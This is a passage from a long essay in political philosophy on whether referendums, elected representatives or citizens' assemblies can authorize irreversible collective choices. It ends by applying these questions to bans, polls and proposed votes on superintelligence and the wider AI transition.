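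With modern lifespans, the same rule would give a term of perhaps 35 years, so the result of Sweden's 1980 nuclear referendum would have expired around 2015. A narrow majority can disappear much sooner, as the Leave majority did after the UK's 2016 Brexit referendum.

Madison's reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, followed in February 1790. He warned that a constitution with an expiry date would encourage factions and might leave the country without a government, and that property would lose value each time the laws protecting it were about to lapse. He also thought Jefferson's principle was incomplete, because the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and people who enjoy the improvements can fairly be asked to help pay for them. A war against an invader, for example, benefits people who aren't yet born. Madison asked only that the debts passed on not exceed the benefits.

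Madison's deeper objection was that even majority rule depends on tacit assent. If silence didn't count as accepting a society's laws, everyone born into it would have to expressly agree to majority rule.

Madison seems right about debts and ordinary laws, although tacit assent is as doubtful here as it was in Locke. But silence can suggest acceptance only if objecting could achieve something, and later generations can't repeal a permanent change. Jefferson's rule doesn't help either, because a law on nuclear power can lapse after 19 years while the spent fuel remains. Madison's balance of debts and benefits covers such cases in principle, but someone has to judge how much each is worth, and a transformative choice may change the values they would judge by.

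### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Goodin calls future people "ontologically disenfranchised", meaning they can't vote because they don't exist yet. Parents can look after their own children's interests fairly well, but this kind of guardianship soon fails for later generations. If everyone has two children, each of us will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. (Goodin gives the figure as 256, but it is 2¹⁰.) Few people can feel a special responsibility for so many strangers, each of whom has 1,023 other ancestors in our generation.

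Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. *Representing future generations* (Thompson, 2010) objects that any number of seats would be arbitrary and that living voters would still have to choose who filled them. Thompson prefers an independent office modeled on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who defended the common people and could veto laws.

Real offices for future generations have been much weaker. Israel created a commissioner in 2001 and let the post lapse after a single term. Hungary set up a separate ombudsman in 2008 and demoted the office four years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't block their decisions. Goodin argues that a majority acts undemocratically when it ignores such an office, because democracy requires protecting people who can't vote. That may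 be true, but a state can still let the office lapse, as Israel did.

Even a powerful commissioner would have trouble knowing what to ask for on behalf of future people. They may come to approve of whichever option their ancestors chose, so predicting their approval may not help the commissioner choose between options. The decision may also determine which people are born, because a policy that changes where people work and whom they meet also changes who has children together and when. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed under the alternative. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

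Suppose a country can conserve its resources or use them up. If it conserves them, 100 people will live a century from now with a well-being of 70 each. If it uses them up, 100 different people will live then with a well-being of 40 each. Those 100 may all be glad to be alive, and none can complain of being worse off, because they would never have existed if the country had conserved its resources. They might all approve of the decision if polled, yet it still seems the worse choice. The case of Deborah, who conceived too soon, raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

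Giving every possible person a proxy vote creates a different problem. Arrhenius shows, in Bowman's volume, that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. For example, if proxies vote in proportion to what their clients would gain, 1,000 people with a well-being of 10 each outvote 100 people with a well-being of 70 each, by 10,000 to 7,000. The electorate would have to choose a crowded future in which life is barely tolerable over one with fewer, happier people.

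### Trustees instead of proxies

Thompson avoids both problems by treating the living as trustees of the democratic process rather than as representatives of particular future people. They should leave their successors "enough and as good" control over collective decisions as they have themselves. They owe this duty to whoever turns out to exist, so it doesn't matter that the decision affects who that is. They also don't have to guess what later generations will want, only make sure that those generations can decide for themselves.

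Trusteeship is a better basis than consent for decisions about the unborn, who can't consent. But it only limits what an electorate may do, so the right to make the change still has to come from the living.

Trusteeship most clearly forbids a majority from ending self-government, whether by abolishing elections or by handing power to a body that later voters can neither influence nor remove. Goodin compares this limit to John Stuart Mill's view that nobody may sell themselves into slavery, because respect for people's choices is no reason to let them give up all future choice. Joining the EU is compatible with this limit if its institutions respond to voters, which is why complaints about its "democratic deficit" matter. Trusteeship also forbids wrecking what self-government depends on, such as schools, honest records and a free press.

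Shaping the values of the next generation is harder to judge, because every generation does it. A country that adopts a new constitution may teach children to admire it, but must not stop them from learning about the alternatives or arguing for them, because then the government would have arranged their approval.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court enforced a similar idea in 2021. It struck down part of a climate law that left most of the necessary emissions cuts until after 2030, when they might have to be drastic enough to restrict almost every kind of freedom. The people who won the case were young but already alive, and the court held that the unborn have no individual rights it could enforce.

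A broader duty to keep every option open would be impossible to fulfill. Building a dam removes the option of an unspoiled valley, and leaving the valley alone may keep later generations too poor to do other things they would value. Doing nothing can also close options, as when a language dies because no school teaches it. Someone has to judge which options matter, again without being sure what later generations will value.

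Thompson's narrower duty avoids this difficulty but permits too much, since a country could lose its forests and minority languages and still hold fair elections. Adding Madison's rule against leaving more debts than benefits therefore makes sense, at least for harms that people will want to avoid whatever else they value, such as the toxic chemicals, foul air and chronic disease that Thompson mentions.

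By these standards, Austrians could have voted either way in 1978 without wronging later generations. Opening the plant would have been acceptable if they had also set aside the money and found a site to store its waste safely, rather than using the electricity and leaving both problems to people who never had a vote.

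## Can elected representatives or a citizens' assembly authorize the choice instead?

Voters who decide for later generations act as trustees, but they have little time for the job. Elected representatives can study a decision for months, question experts and revisit it when something changes. It might therefore be better to let them make a transformative choice, if an election gives them the right to do so.

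Politicians call that right a mandate. A general mandate lets a government run the country as it thinks best until the next election, while a specific mandate lets it carry out a particular promise. In Britain a specific mandate has some practical force, because by convention the unelected House of Lords doesn't block a bill the governing party promised in its manifesto.

### Judgment or instructions

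In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Edmund Burke told the voters who had just sent him to Parliament that he would not take instructions from them. He said he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work. He argued that lawmaking requires reasoning, and he saw no sense in a system where "the determination precedes the discussion" and the people who decide may live three hundred miles from the debate. He also thought a member should serve the whole nation, even against the wishes of his own town.

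Burke's representative is a trustee, who uses her own judgment, rather than a delegate, who does what voters told her to do. Burke argued that representatives should serve the whole nation, not just the district that elected them. That doesn't count against a national manifesto or a referendum, because the instructions then come from the whole country. He also objected that instructions decide a question before it has been discussed. This objection applies strongly to transformative choices, where so much comes to light after people have voted.

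Suppose a party promises a policy that will bring a benefit of 10 if conditions stay the same and a harm of 20 if they change, and there is a 30% chance that they will change. A delegate who keeps the promise regardless produces an expected benefit of

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A trustee waits to see what happens, then decides correctly with probability *q* whether to go ahead. Her expected benefit is

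0.7 × 10*q* − 0.3 × 20(1 − *q*) = 13*q* − 6

which is higher than the delegate's if *q* is above 7/13, or about 54%. She needs to be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, as long as she is trying to serve the voters. If she would rather please a donor, they are safer holding her to the manifesto.

A general mandate suits events that nobody foresaw, because voters have chosen people to deal with whatever comes up. No party's manifesto at the British election of December 2019 included closing the schools, but three months later a pandemic gave the government good reason to close them. A specific mandate would not have helped, because it covers only what the party thought of beforehand.

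With an optional transformation, unlike a pandemic, the government could leave things as they are. The idea of a mandate traditionally includes a rule that, except in emergencies, governments shouldn't make major innovations until voters have had a chance to consider them at an election. That seems fair, but voters would still have to consider something they can't yet picture. The trustee's only advantage is also what she learns before deciding. She may learn the terms and the likely drawbacks, but she knows no better than anyone else what people will come to value afterwards.

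### What an election result leaves out

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, called the presidential mandate a myth. He broke the usual claim into four steps: (1) an election gives the winner legal authority; (2) it shows which candidate the most voters put first; (3) a majority chose the winner because they wanted his policies; and (4) those policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees. Dahl accepted the first two steps, but the third may be false, and the fourth depends on it.

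Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won by landslides, but Dahl cites research by Stanley Kelley, who found that no more than 21% of survey respondents gave any one of the winner's major policies as a reason to like him or his party. Ronald Reagan's supporters claimed a mandate for a long list of changes in 1980, but Reagan won 50.9% of the vote, and many of his voters mainly wanted Jimmy Carter out of office.

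Voters' motives are only part of the problem. Suppose each voter cares equally about three issues and votes for the party she agrees with on at least two of them.

| Voters | Preferred policy on taxes | On schools | On nuclear power | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Red's | Blue's | Blue's | Blue |
| 20% | Blue's | Red's | Blue's | Blue |
| 20% | Blue's | Blue's | Red's | Blue |
| 40% | Red's | Red's | Red's | Red |

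A party can win an election by 60% to 40% even though, on each issue, 60% of voters prefer the other party's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Something like it may have happened in Taiwan, where voters in 2018 repealed the Democratic Progressive Party's deadline for ending nuclear power but re-elected the party in 2020.

An election dominated by one question comes closer to giving a specific mandate. In 1832 Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Bank of the United States and then campaigned for re-election largely on the veto. Dahl notes that even some of Jackson's opponents privately saw the result as something like popular approval of the veto. Few elections center so much on one question, and even in this one many people presumably voted for Jackson for other reasons.

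Kelley thought surveys had solved the problem by showing why people vote as they do. Dahl agreed they could help, but pointed out that winners claim their mandates long before anyone has analyzed the surveys. Telling a pollster that you favor a policy also doesn't authorize a government to carry it out.

Dahl still thought that an election gives the winner the right to try to get policies adopted by constitutional means, and that members of Congress have the same right to try to stop them. This seems the best account of Britain's December 2019 election. The Conservatives won a comfortable majority in Parliament, but slightly more than half of voters chose parties that wanted another referendum. So the result couldn't show that most people supported Boris Johnson's withdrawal agreement, but it did entitle the government to put the agreement to Parliament, which passed it.

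Czechoslovakia's elected representatives divided the country on the authority of an election, without a referendum. In June 1992 Czechs and Slovaks elected parties that couldn't agree on how to govern together, and the two winning leaders negotiated a separation. Polls that autumn found that little more than a third of people in either republic wanted to divide the country. Many signed petitions for a referendum, but in November the federal parliament voted to end the federation, and the country split in two on 1 January 1993.

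The members of that parliament had a right to try, in Dahl's sense, and the deadlock was real. But voters had given them power for a few years, and they used it to make a permanent change. A temporary mandate lets representatives make changes that later voters can reverse, but not dissolve the country. Many Czechs and Slovaks came to approve of the separation, though they might also have come to approve of staying together.

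### Powers that representatives only borrow

In the *Second Treatise*, Locke gives a reason why the tenant's position matters. He argues that only the people can decide who makes their laws. A legislature can't hand over its lawmaking power, because it holds that power only by a grant from the people, who gave it authority "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Similarly, parents who leave their child with a babysitter haven't allowed her to choose another family for the child.

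Parliaments nevertheless routinely let ministers and regulators make detailed rules. This is usually harmless because parliament can cancel the rules and take the power back. Locke's limit matters most when a transfer is hard to undo, or when the new lawmakers don't answer to anyone the voters can remove.

Judges have had to decide where that limit lies in cases about European treaties. In 1972, Irish voters agreed to join the European Communities. In 1986, their government wanted to ratify the Single European Act, a treaty that extended majority voting among the member states and committed them to coordinate foreign policy. Raymond Crotty, an economist, sued to get a referendum. Cahill (2023), in *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*, recounts that on Christmas Eve Crotty won an order halting ratification.

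Crotty argued that the 1972 vote covered the Communities only as they then stood. The government replied that voters had joined a developing organization and so had accepted its development. The Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) held that the vote covered later changes that didn't alter the Communities' "essential scope or objectives", but wasn't an "open-ended authority" to agree to any change. All five judges thought the extra majority voting was within that limit.

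The judges split three to two on foreign policy. The dissenters thought Ireland was only taking on a duty to consult the other members and listen to them, since nobody could overrule its final decision. The majority thought even a binding promise to consult took away some of the state's freedom. Mr Justice Walsh held that the government was free to make foreign policy but not to give up that freedom, and that only the people could agree to the change. The Irish government then called a referendum for 26 May (Hansard, 1987), and nearly 70% of those who voted said yes.

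The court's test is a sensible way to decide how long a vote on a process continues to authorize its results. Under a similar test, a Slovak who voted to join the EU in 2003 might have had a stronger objection to the later rescue fund than to Slovakia being outvoted on asylum.

But the judges had to work out what the people "must be deemed" to have had in mind in 1972, which is as hard as working out why people voted for Reagan. Small steps may also each pass the test but add up to something no voter would have recognized. Irish judges still disagree about where the limit lies. Cahill reports that in 2012 they ruled six to one that the government could join the euro countries' permanent rescue fund without a referendum. In 2022 a majority held that Ireland couldn't ratify a trade agreement with Canada unless parliament first changed other laws.

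Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a firmer limit when it reviewed the EU's Lisbon treaty. According to its *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), representatives have no mandate to give up the constitution's basic principles, which include democracy and the rule of law. They also may not take Germany into a European federal state. That would transfer sovereignty irrevocably, so only the German people could approve it directly.

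The judges found that the Lisbon treaty didn't go that far. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), they approved the treaty but struck down part of an accompanying German law that gave parliament too little say over later changes. For example, the treaty let governments move some subjects from unanimous to majority voting without negotiating a new treaty. After the ruling, Germany's representative could generally agree to such a move only if parliament had first passed a law. The judges also ruled that Germany couldn't let the EU decide the extent of its own powers.

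This gives representatives a way to authorize a change when nobody can predict the outcome. They approve one step, keep the power to refuse the next and can still withdraw. Halberstam and Mollers (2009) quote the court's description of EU membership as a "reversible self-commitment". The method works less well if each step makes it more expensive to stop. France, for example, had dozens of reactors running or under construction before anyone proposed a vote.

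It is less clear why a direct vote would be enough for an irrevocable step. It would address the complaint that representatives gave away a power that didn't belong to them. But voters still wouldn't know any more about life after the transfer, and their children would lose the power too. The German judges left open whether even the people could abandon the constitution's basic principles. West Germany's state parliaments approved that constitution in 1949 without a popular vote.

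After Britain voted to leave the EU, ministers wanted to give notice without asking Parliament. In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against them by eight to three in the *Miller* case, because leaving would change British law and remove rights that people had under it, and the referendum hadn't itself changed the law. Parliament could have required ministers to act on the result. Its act for the 2011 referendum on how to elect MPs obliged them to introduce the new system if voters approved it, but the act that set up the Brexit referendum contained no such instruction.

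MPs were therefore legally free to refuse. Kenneth Clarke, the only Conservative to vote against the bill in its first big Commons vote, acted as a trustee in Burke's sense. Many other MPs who had wanted to remain acted as delegates and voted to start the process. The judges had decided who could change the law, but not how much weight MPs should give the referendum.

### Asking a smaller public

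The sociologist Claus Offe (2017), in *Referendum vs. Institutionalized Deliberation*, thinks that MPs surrendered their judgment when they agreed to hold the Brexit referendum. In his view, a parliament can't give its lawmaking power to anyone else, even the voters, and David Cameron couldn't bind the country by promising to do whatever they decided. Locke's argument that a legislature can't transfer its power doesn't quite support this, because the power came from the people, and a parliament that holds a referendum is consulting them rather than handing the power to a third party.

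Offe is more persuasive about what a referendum leaves out. Democracies normally reach decisions by arguing and bargaining as well as by voting, and a ballot with two options leaves little room for arguing or bargaining. Voters can punish a government for a bad policy at the next election, but after a referendum they can hold only themselves responsible. He concludes that countries shouldn't use simple-majority referendums for important questions whose long-term results are unknown.

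His alternative is to add panels of citizens, chosen by lottery, to the ordinary work of parliament. A year before a decision, a fifth of parliament's members could call for two panels, each with fewer than a hundred people. The panels would meet in two very different places for up to six months, hear experts with a range of views and publish their recommendations with reasons. The advice would not be binding, though a government that rejected it might have to explain why.

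The second panel is useful because a small panel can differ from the public by chance. Suppose 55% of the public would support a proposal if everyone heard the evidence. A random panel of 99 people has about an 84% chance of producing a majority on the same side, so the odds that it reflects informed opinion are about 5 to 1. If two panels agree, the odds rise to about 28 to 1 (0.84² ÷ 0.16²). They will disagree about 27% of the time, which suggests that opinion is closely divided. These odds are too high if both panels hear the same misleading expert, and they measure only agreement with informed opinion, which may be wrong.

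Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is the best-known success. In 1983, 67% of voters approved a constitutional clause giving the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and politicians long avoided the subject afterward. The government eventually appointed a judge to chair an assembly of 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population. They studied the question over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017. At the end, 87% voted against keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% wanted abortion to be legal without the woman having to give a reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and the government published an outline of the law it would pass. In May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66% to 34%.

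An 87% majority among 99 people is very unlikely to be due to chance in who was selected. But members voted by only 56% to 44% to replace the clause rather than delete it, and a different 99 people could easily have voted the other way.

Two Canadian provinces used citizens' assemblies to propose new electoral systems. British Columbia chose 160 people, nearly all of them one man and one woman from each electoral district, who spent most of 2004 on the task. Their proposal narrowly missed its 60% threshold in a 2005 referendum, and support fell sharply in a second referendum in 2009. The proposal from Ontario's assembly received even less support.

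| Assembly | Support among members | Support among voters |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 146 to 7 (95%) | 57.7% in 2005, 39.1% in 2009 |
| Ontario, 2007 | 94 to 8 (92%) | 36.9% |
| Ireland on abortion, 2017 | 64% for access without giving a reason | 66.4% for removing the ban |

The close match in Ireland was partly luck, because the assembly and the electorate answered different questions. A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, led to two proposals to change what the constitution says about families and care. In March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family proposal and 73.9% rejected the care proposal, though this may be partly because the government's wording was weaker than the assembly had recommended.

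Abortion may have been an easier subject for an assembly because most people already understood it and many had personal experience of it. Electoral systems, the subject of the Canadian assemblies, are unfamiliar, and members learned a great deal that other voters never did. A transformative choice is likely to be more like the Canadian cases, with assembly members knowing much more about it than other voters.

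### Should everyone else defer?

That gap is the basis of the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to giving assemblies the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that members resemble the public when they arrive, but then hear evidence and change their minds, as intended. By the end they no longer think like the public, so a citizen who wasn't there can't assume she would have reached the same conclusion. She might have sided with the 36% of Irish members who didn't support allowing abortion without a stated reason.

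A citizen outside the assembly could read its reasons and decide whether they convince her, but then she is using her own judgment, not deferring. Lafont calls it blind deference if she has to accept the result without judging the reasons herself. She has no say in the decision and can't vote the members out. Lafont does see a use for assemblies that inform public debate or challenge what a government is doing, as long as they leave other citizens to make up their own minds.

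The objection becomes stronger when the choice is transformative. Months of hearings may change members' priorities as well as their beliefs, while everyone else's stay the same. Yet the members haven't lived under the new arrangement, so they can't report on it as parents can on having children. Offe hopes that deliberation will produce decisions people won't regret. Deliberation can prevent regret from misunderstanding the terms, but it is unlikely to prevent regret from wanting different things later.

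Hélène Landemore, who defends large and varied groups of decision-makers, replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections also require deference, since few voters read the bills their representatives pass. An assembly at least gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, whereas elections favor people with money, confidence and connections. Deference to an assembly also need not be blind, because the assembly can hold hearings in public, take suggestions from outsiders and send its proposals to a referendum. A majority can also approve the use of assemblies in advance, as it might approve any other institution.

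The comparison with elections is fair, because voting for a party is a poor way to control any one policy, as Ostrogorski's paradox illustrates. The equal chance of selection is worth less than it sounds, since each of Ireland's roughly 3.5 million adults has about a 1 in 35,000 chance of joining an assembly of 99. A single vote in a referendum is also very unlikely to decide the result, but it at least gives each voter a part in the decision.

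Landemore's safeguards answer Lafont best when they return the decision to the public. When a referendum follows, as in Ireland, the assembly advises and the voters authorize the choice. Without a referendum, the assembly's authority depends on whoever set it up. If a parliament decided on its own to give an assembly the final word, it would be making legislators, which Locke denied it could do.

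In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the climate proposals of a French citizens' assembly of 150 people chosen by lottery would go "without filter" to a parliamentary vote, a referendum or direct regulation. He immediately rejected three of the assembly's 149 proposals, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. In early 2021 the members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Even if Macron had kept his promise and sent every proposal on unchanged, the assembly wouldn't have had the final word, because lawmakers or voters could still have rejected whatever he put to them.

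An assembly that voters had approved in advance would have a better claim. Voters might reasonably let one redraw electoral districts or set politicians' pay, since they could change the rules later if they disliked the results. It is harder to see how they could authorize an assembly to make an irreversible transformative choice before they knew what it would propose. Their approval would be another general mandate, and they could not correct a mistake at a later election. For such a choice, the Irish order is safer, in which an assembly examines the options, parliament writes the terms and the whole electorate votes before anything becomes permanent.

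## What could a vote on the AI transition authorize?

No country has yet asked its voters whether they want the AI transition, the change to a society in which AI systems take over most of people's work and many of their decisions. Campaigners, pollsters and legislators have mostly asked about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. But a country could hand over most of its office work and many of its official decisions to systems well short of superintelligence. A voter may welcome that while opposing superintelligence, or may oppose both because she fears for her job.

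### What the public has been asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed the statement.

This division of labor is sensible because scientists are better placed to judge whether a system is controllable, while the public is better placed to judge whether it wants one. But the signatories did not specify how to measure buy-in or which public has to give it. A 51% vote in an American referendum would be a very different standard from steady majorities in every large country.

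Polls suggest that Americans so far do not support the AI transition. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

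The first answer is about companies, so someone who would trust a government project but not a private one could be among the 58%. It also doesn't separate people who want a permanent ban from people who want to wait. The Future of Life Institute's own survey, a year earlier, found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. If scientists declared it safe, those two groups would disagree about whether to build it, much as supporters of different kinds of Brexit disagreed about how to leave.

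Mousicos suggested that fears about AI might influence the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded afterwards that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favored safety rules did well and those funded by the AI industry did badly. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The new Congress can claim a general mandate to legislate on AI, and perhaps a specific one on those subjects, but it has no specific mandate to build or ban superintelligence.

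Transformer counted three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three has become law. The US constitution does not provide for a national referendum, so Americans would most likely have to rely on their representatives or on votes in individual states.

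A Minnesota bill from March 2026 shows what a state vote might look like. The National Constitution Center's *Minnesota considers banning free speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* quotes the proposed ballot question on whether to amend the state constitution to say "that artificial intelligence does not have the right to free speech". The question is short and clear, but critics said the amendment might also restrict people who use AI tools to write their own speeches. If voters had approved it, judges would have had to work out whom it affected.

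In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the country. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The government refused, but it was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

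Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That is a specific mandate to regulate them, but it does not cover a ban. Parliament could still pass one, since it may legislate on matters no manifesto covered, and a later parliament could repeal it.

### Bloomington's ban

Bloomington, Indiana, a university city of about 80,000 people, got further than either national legislature. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reports that Councilmember Dave Rollo withdrew an earlier resolution calling for a moratorium on general AI after Indiana University gave its views. In June 2026 the council passed a similar resolution 9–0. City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes it as a call for a moratorium until the technology is guaranteed to align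 with human values and well-being.

A resolution only expresses an opinion, so Rollo next proposed a law. On 4 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to ban distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes the law as a temporary measure to make up for the lack of state and federal rules. The city could fine violators or refer them to the county prosecutor.

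An early draft of the ban would have allowed repeal only if 95% of registered voters approved. The council amended the draft several times before the final vote, so this clause may not have survived. The clause would have made repeal practically impossible, since the attempt would fail if more than 5% of registered voters stayed home, even if everyone else voted for it. Passing the ban took only a majority of the nine-member council. It is hard to see where the council would get the authority to bind later voters so much more tightly than it was bound itself, especially with a measure it considered temporary.

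Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign the ordinance. In Indiana, an ordinance counts as vetoed if the mayor neither signs nor returns it within ten days. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) reports that she accepted that the risks deserved serious consideration, but did not know how the city would identify violations or what authority it had to regulate them. She also worried that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity, and that the ordinance might discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in Bloomington. Rollo had told the council the night before that the ban didn't cover anything local businesses or the university were using. After her statement, he called superintelligence "a deadly risk for everyone" and said he still hoped to work with her on a version she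 might sign.

The council could override the veto at its meeting on 2 December. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban* (Askins, 2026) explains that an override required six of the nine votes, one fewer than the ordinance had received. But members sometimes change their votes. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure* describes a street closure that passed 5–4 in June but got only four votes in the attempt to override Mayor Thomson's veto, because Rollo changed sides.

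This law didn't need a referendum, because an elected council may ban a dangerous product and a later council could normally lift the ban. Thomson's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer, because a company could run a superintelligent system in another state and serve customers in Bloomington over the internet. The city would have to monitor its residents to stop them from using the system, and they would still be affected by whatever it did elsewhere. ControlAI's British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, raises the same concern because it would set up monitoring and control powers as well as a ban. Voters who approve a ban haven't necessarily approved the surveillance needed to enforce it, so a ballot should describe both.

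### By what right do companies build it?

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what democratic authorization a few companies have to build a technology that could remake society for everyone. A company might answer that it doesn't need authorization, because people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, just as they can open a bakery without a referendum.

That answer works for products people can refuse, such as a bakery's bread, but workers can't opt out of a labor market in which their employer's competitors have replaced staff with AI. The more an activity imposes on people who never agreed to it, the more its defenders need to show beyond its legality. Lazar's writing on power distinguishes what power is used for and how it is used from who has the right to use it. A company could have excellent aims and careful safety tests and still lack that right.

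Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes hasn't agreed to the AI transition, just as Locke's traveler didn't join a society by using its roads. Companies therefore can't cite their customers as evidence of consent. Some companies seem to accept that they need more than customers. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically what limits to put on AI systems, and admitted that they didn't yet know how to arrange this.

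If superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone, then arguably only the consent of humanity could permit it. On this view, an American majority can accept a risk to Americans but has no right to accept one for Kenyans. The second part seems right, and it limits what any national vote can authorize. But humanity's consent would be hard to get. Even if 99.99% of the world's roughly eight billion people agreed, some 800,000 would still refuse, and children couldn't agree at all. A worldwide majority vote would be more practical, but it wouldn't be humanity's consent, because the majority would be imposing the risk on everyone else.

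Requiring everyone's consent before anyone may build superintelligence also lets any one person preserve the status quo. A patient whose disease an AI system might have cured never consented to going without that system. The usual reply is that failing to cure her leaves her no worse off than she was, whereas building a dangerous system exposes her to a new threat. Many people find that distinction persuasive, but it matters less the more confident someone is that AI will save lives.

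The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot consent to superintelligence, even in principle. He compares building it to an experiment on human subjects, who have to understand what they are agreeing to, and he says nobody can explain or predict what such a system will do.

Yampolskiy's argument is strong against anyone who claims that voters have consented. It doesn't show that a vote would be pointless, since a vote can authorize things without everyone's consent. The argument also applies only to approval. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding it, and voters can reject superintelligence without being able to imagine it. A society's refusal does affect members who would have accepted, but their informed consent isn't usually needed to stop someone from endangering others.

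### A global assembly as a witness

Hélène Landemore, who defends citizens' assemblies, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, have proposed a global citizens' assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the problem that no AI company can safely slow down alone, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September 2026 and Elon Musk agreed. The US and Chinese governments are in the same position, and American companies cite Chinese competition as a reason not to regulate them.

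Landemore and Tang compare this to a "stag hunt", named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but goes after a hare if she expects someone else to leave. Suppose slowing down is worth 10 to each AI company if all the others do too and nothing otherwise, while racing is worth 4 whatever the others do. A company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will.

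If a company has five rivals and each is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵), so the company races even though it would prefer a slowdown. If better information raised its confidence in each rival to 90%, the chance would be 59% and it would slow down without being forced. For that, it needs a way to check on its rivals and an observer they all trust.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to their own employees', which would help with the checking. But Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival government would trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply risk thresholds the companies wrote. They want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

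The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing while everyone else slows down were worth 12 instead of 4, a company would race even if it were certain its rivals would slow down, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers the danger small, or thinks a lead would be permanent, will disagree, and restraining it would take more than information.

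An assembly is easier to justify as a witness than as a decision-maker, because it can report that a company broke its promise without having the right to give anyone orders. It would need that right to set the pace of AI for the world, and Cristina Lafont's objection to deferring to assemblies would then apply on a huge scale. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include about 42 Americans, and the other 340 million Americans would have to accept its decision. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to disagree with their governments. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery presented a declaration at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, and governments were free to ignore it.

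### If nobody ever decides

There may be no single great decision to vote on. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the pace of AI's effects depends less on inventions than on how quickly people and organizations adopt them. If so, much of the transition will consist of ordinary decisions, such as whether a hospital may discharge patients on an AI system's advice, whether a benefits office may let one reject a claim, and who pays when the system makes a mistake.

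Such decisions are better suited to authorization because people can picture them, officials can try them in one place first, and legislatures already have the authority to make and reverse them. A citizen who loses a benefit can appeal against a specific rule, which helps her more than having once voted on the future of society.

A series of small decisions can produce a result that nobody chose. Suppose each year AI systems take over 7% of the important decisions people still make. After ten years they would make about half of the important decisions people make now (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%), and after twenty about three quarters. No single year's change looks big enough to need a referendum. Irish judges faced a similar problem when deciding how far the European Communities could develop before voters had to approve them again.

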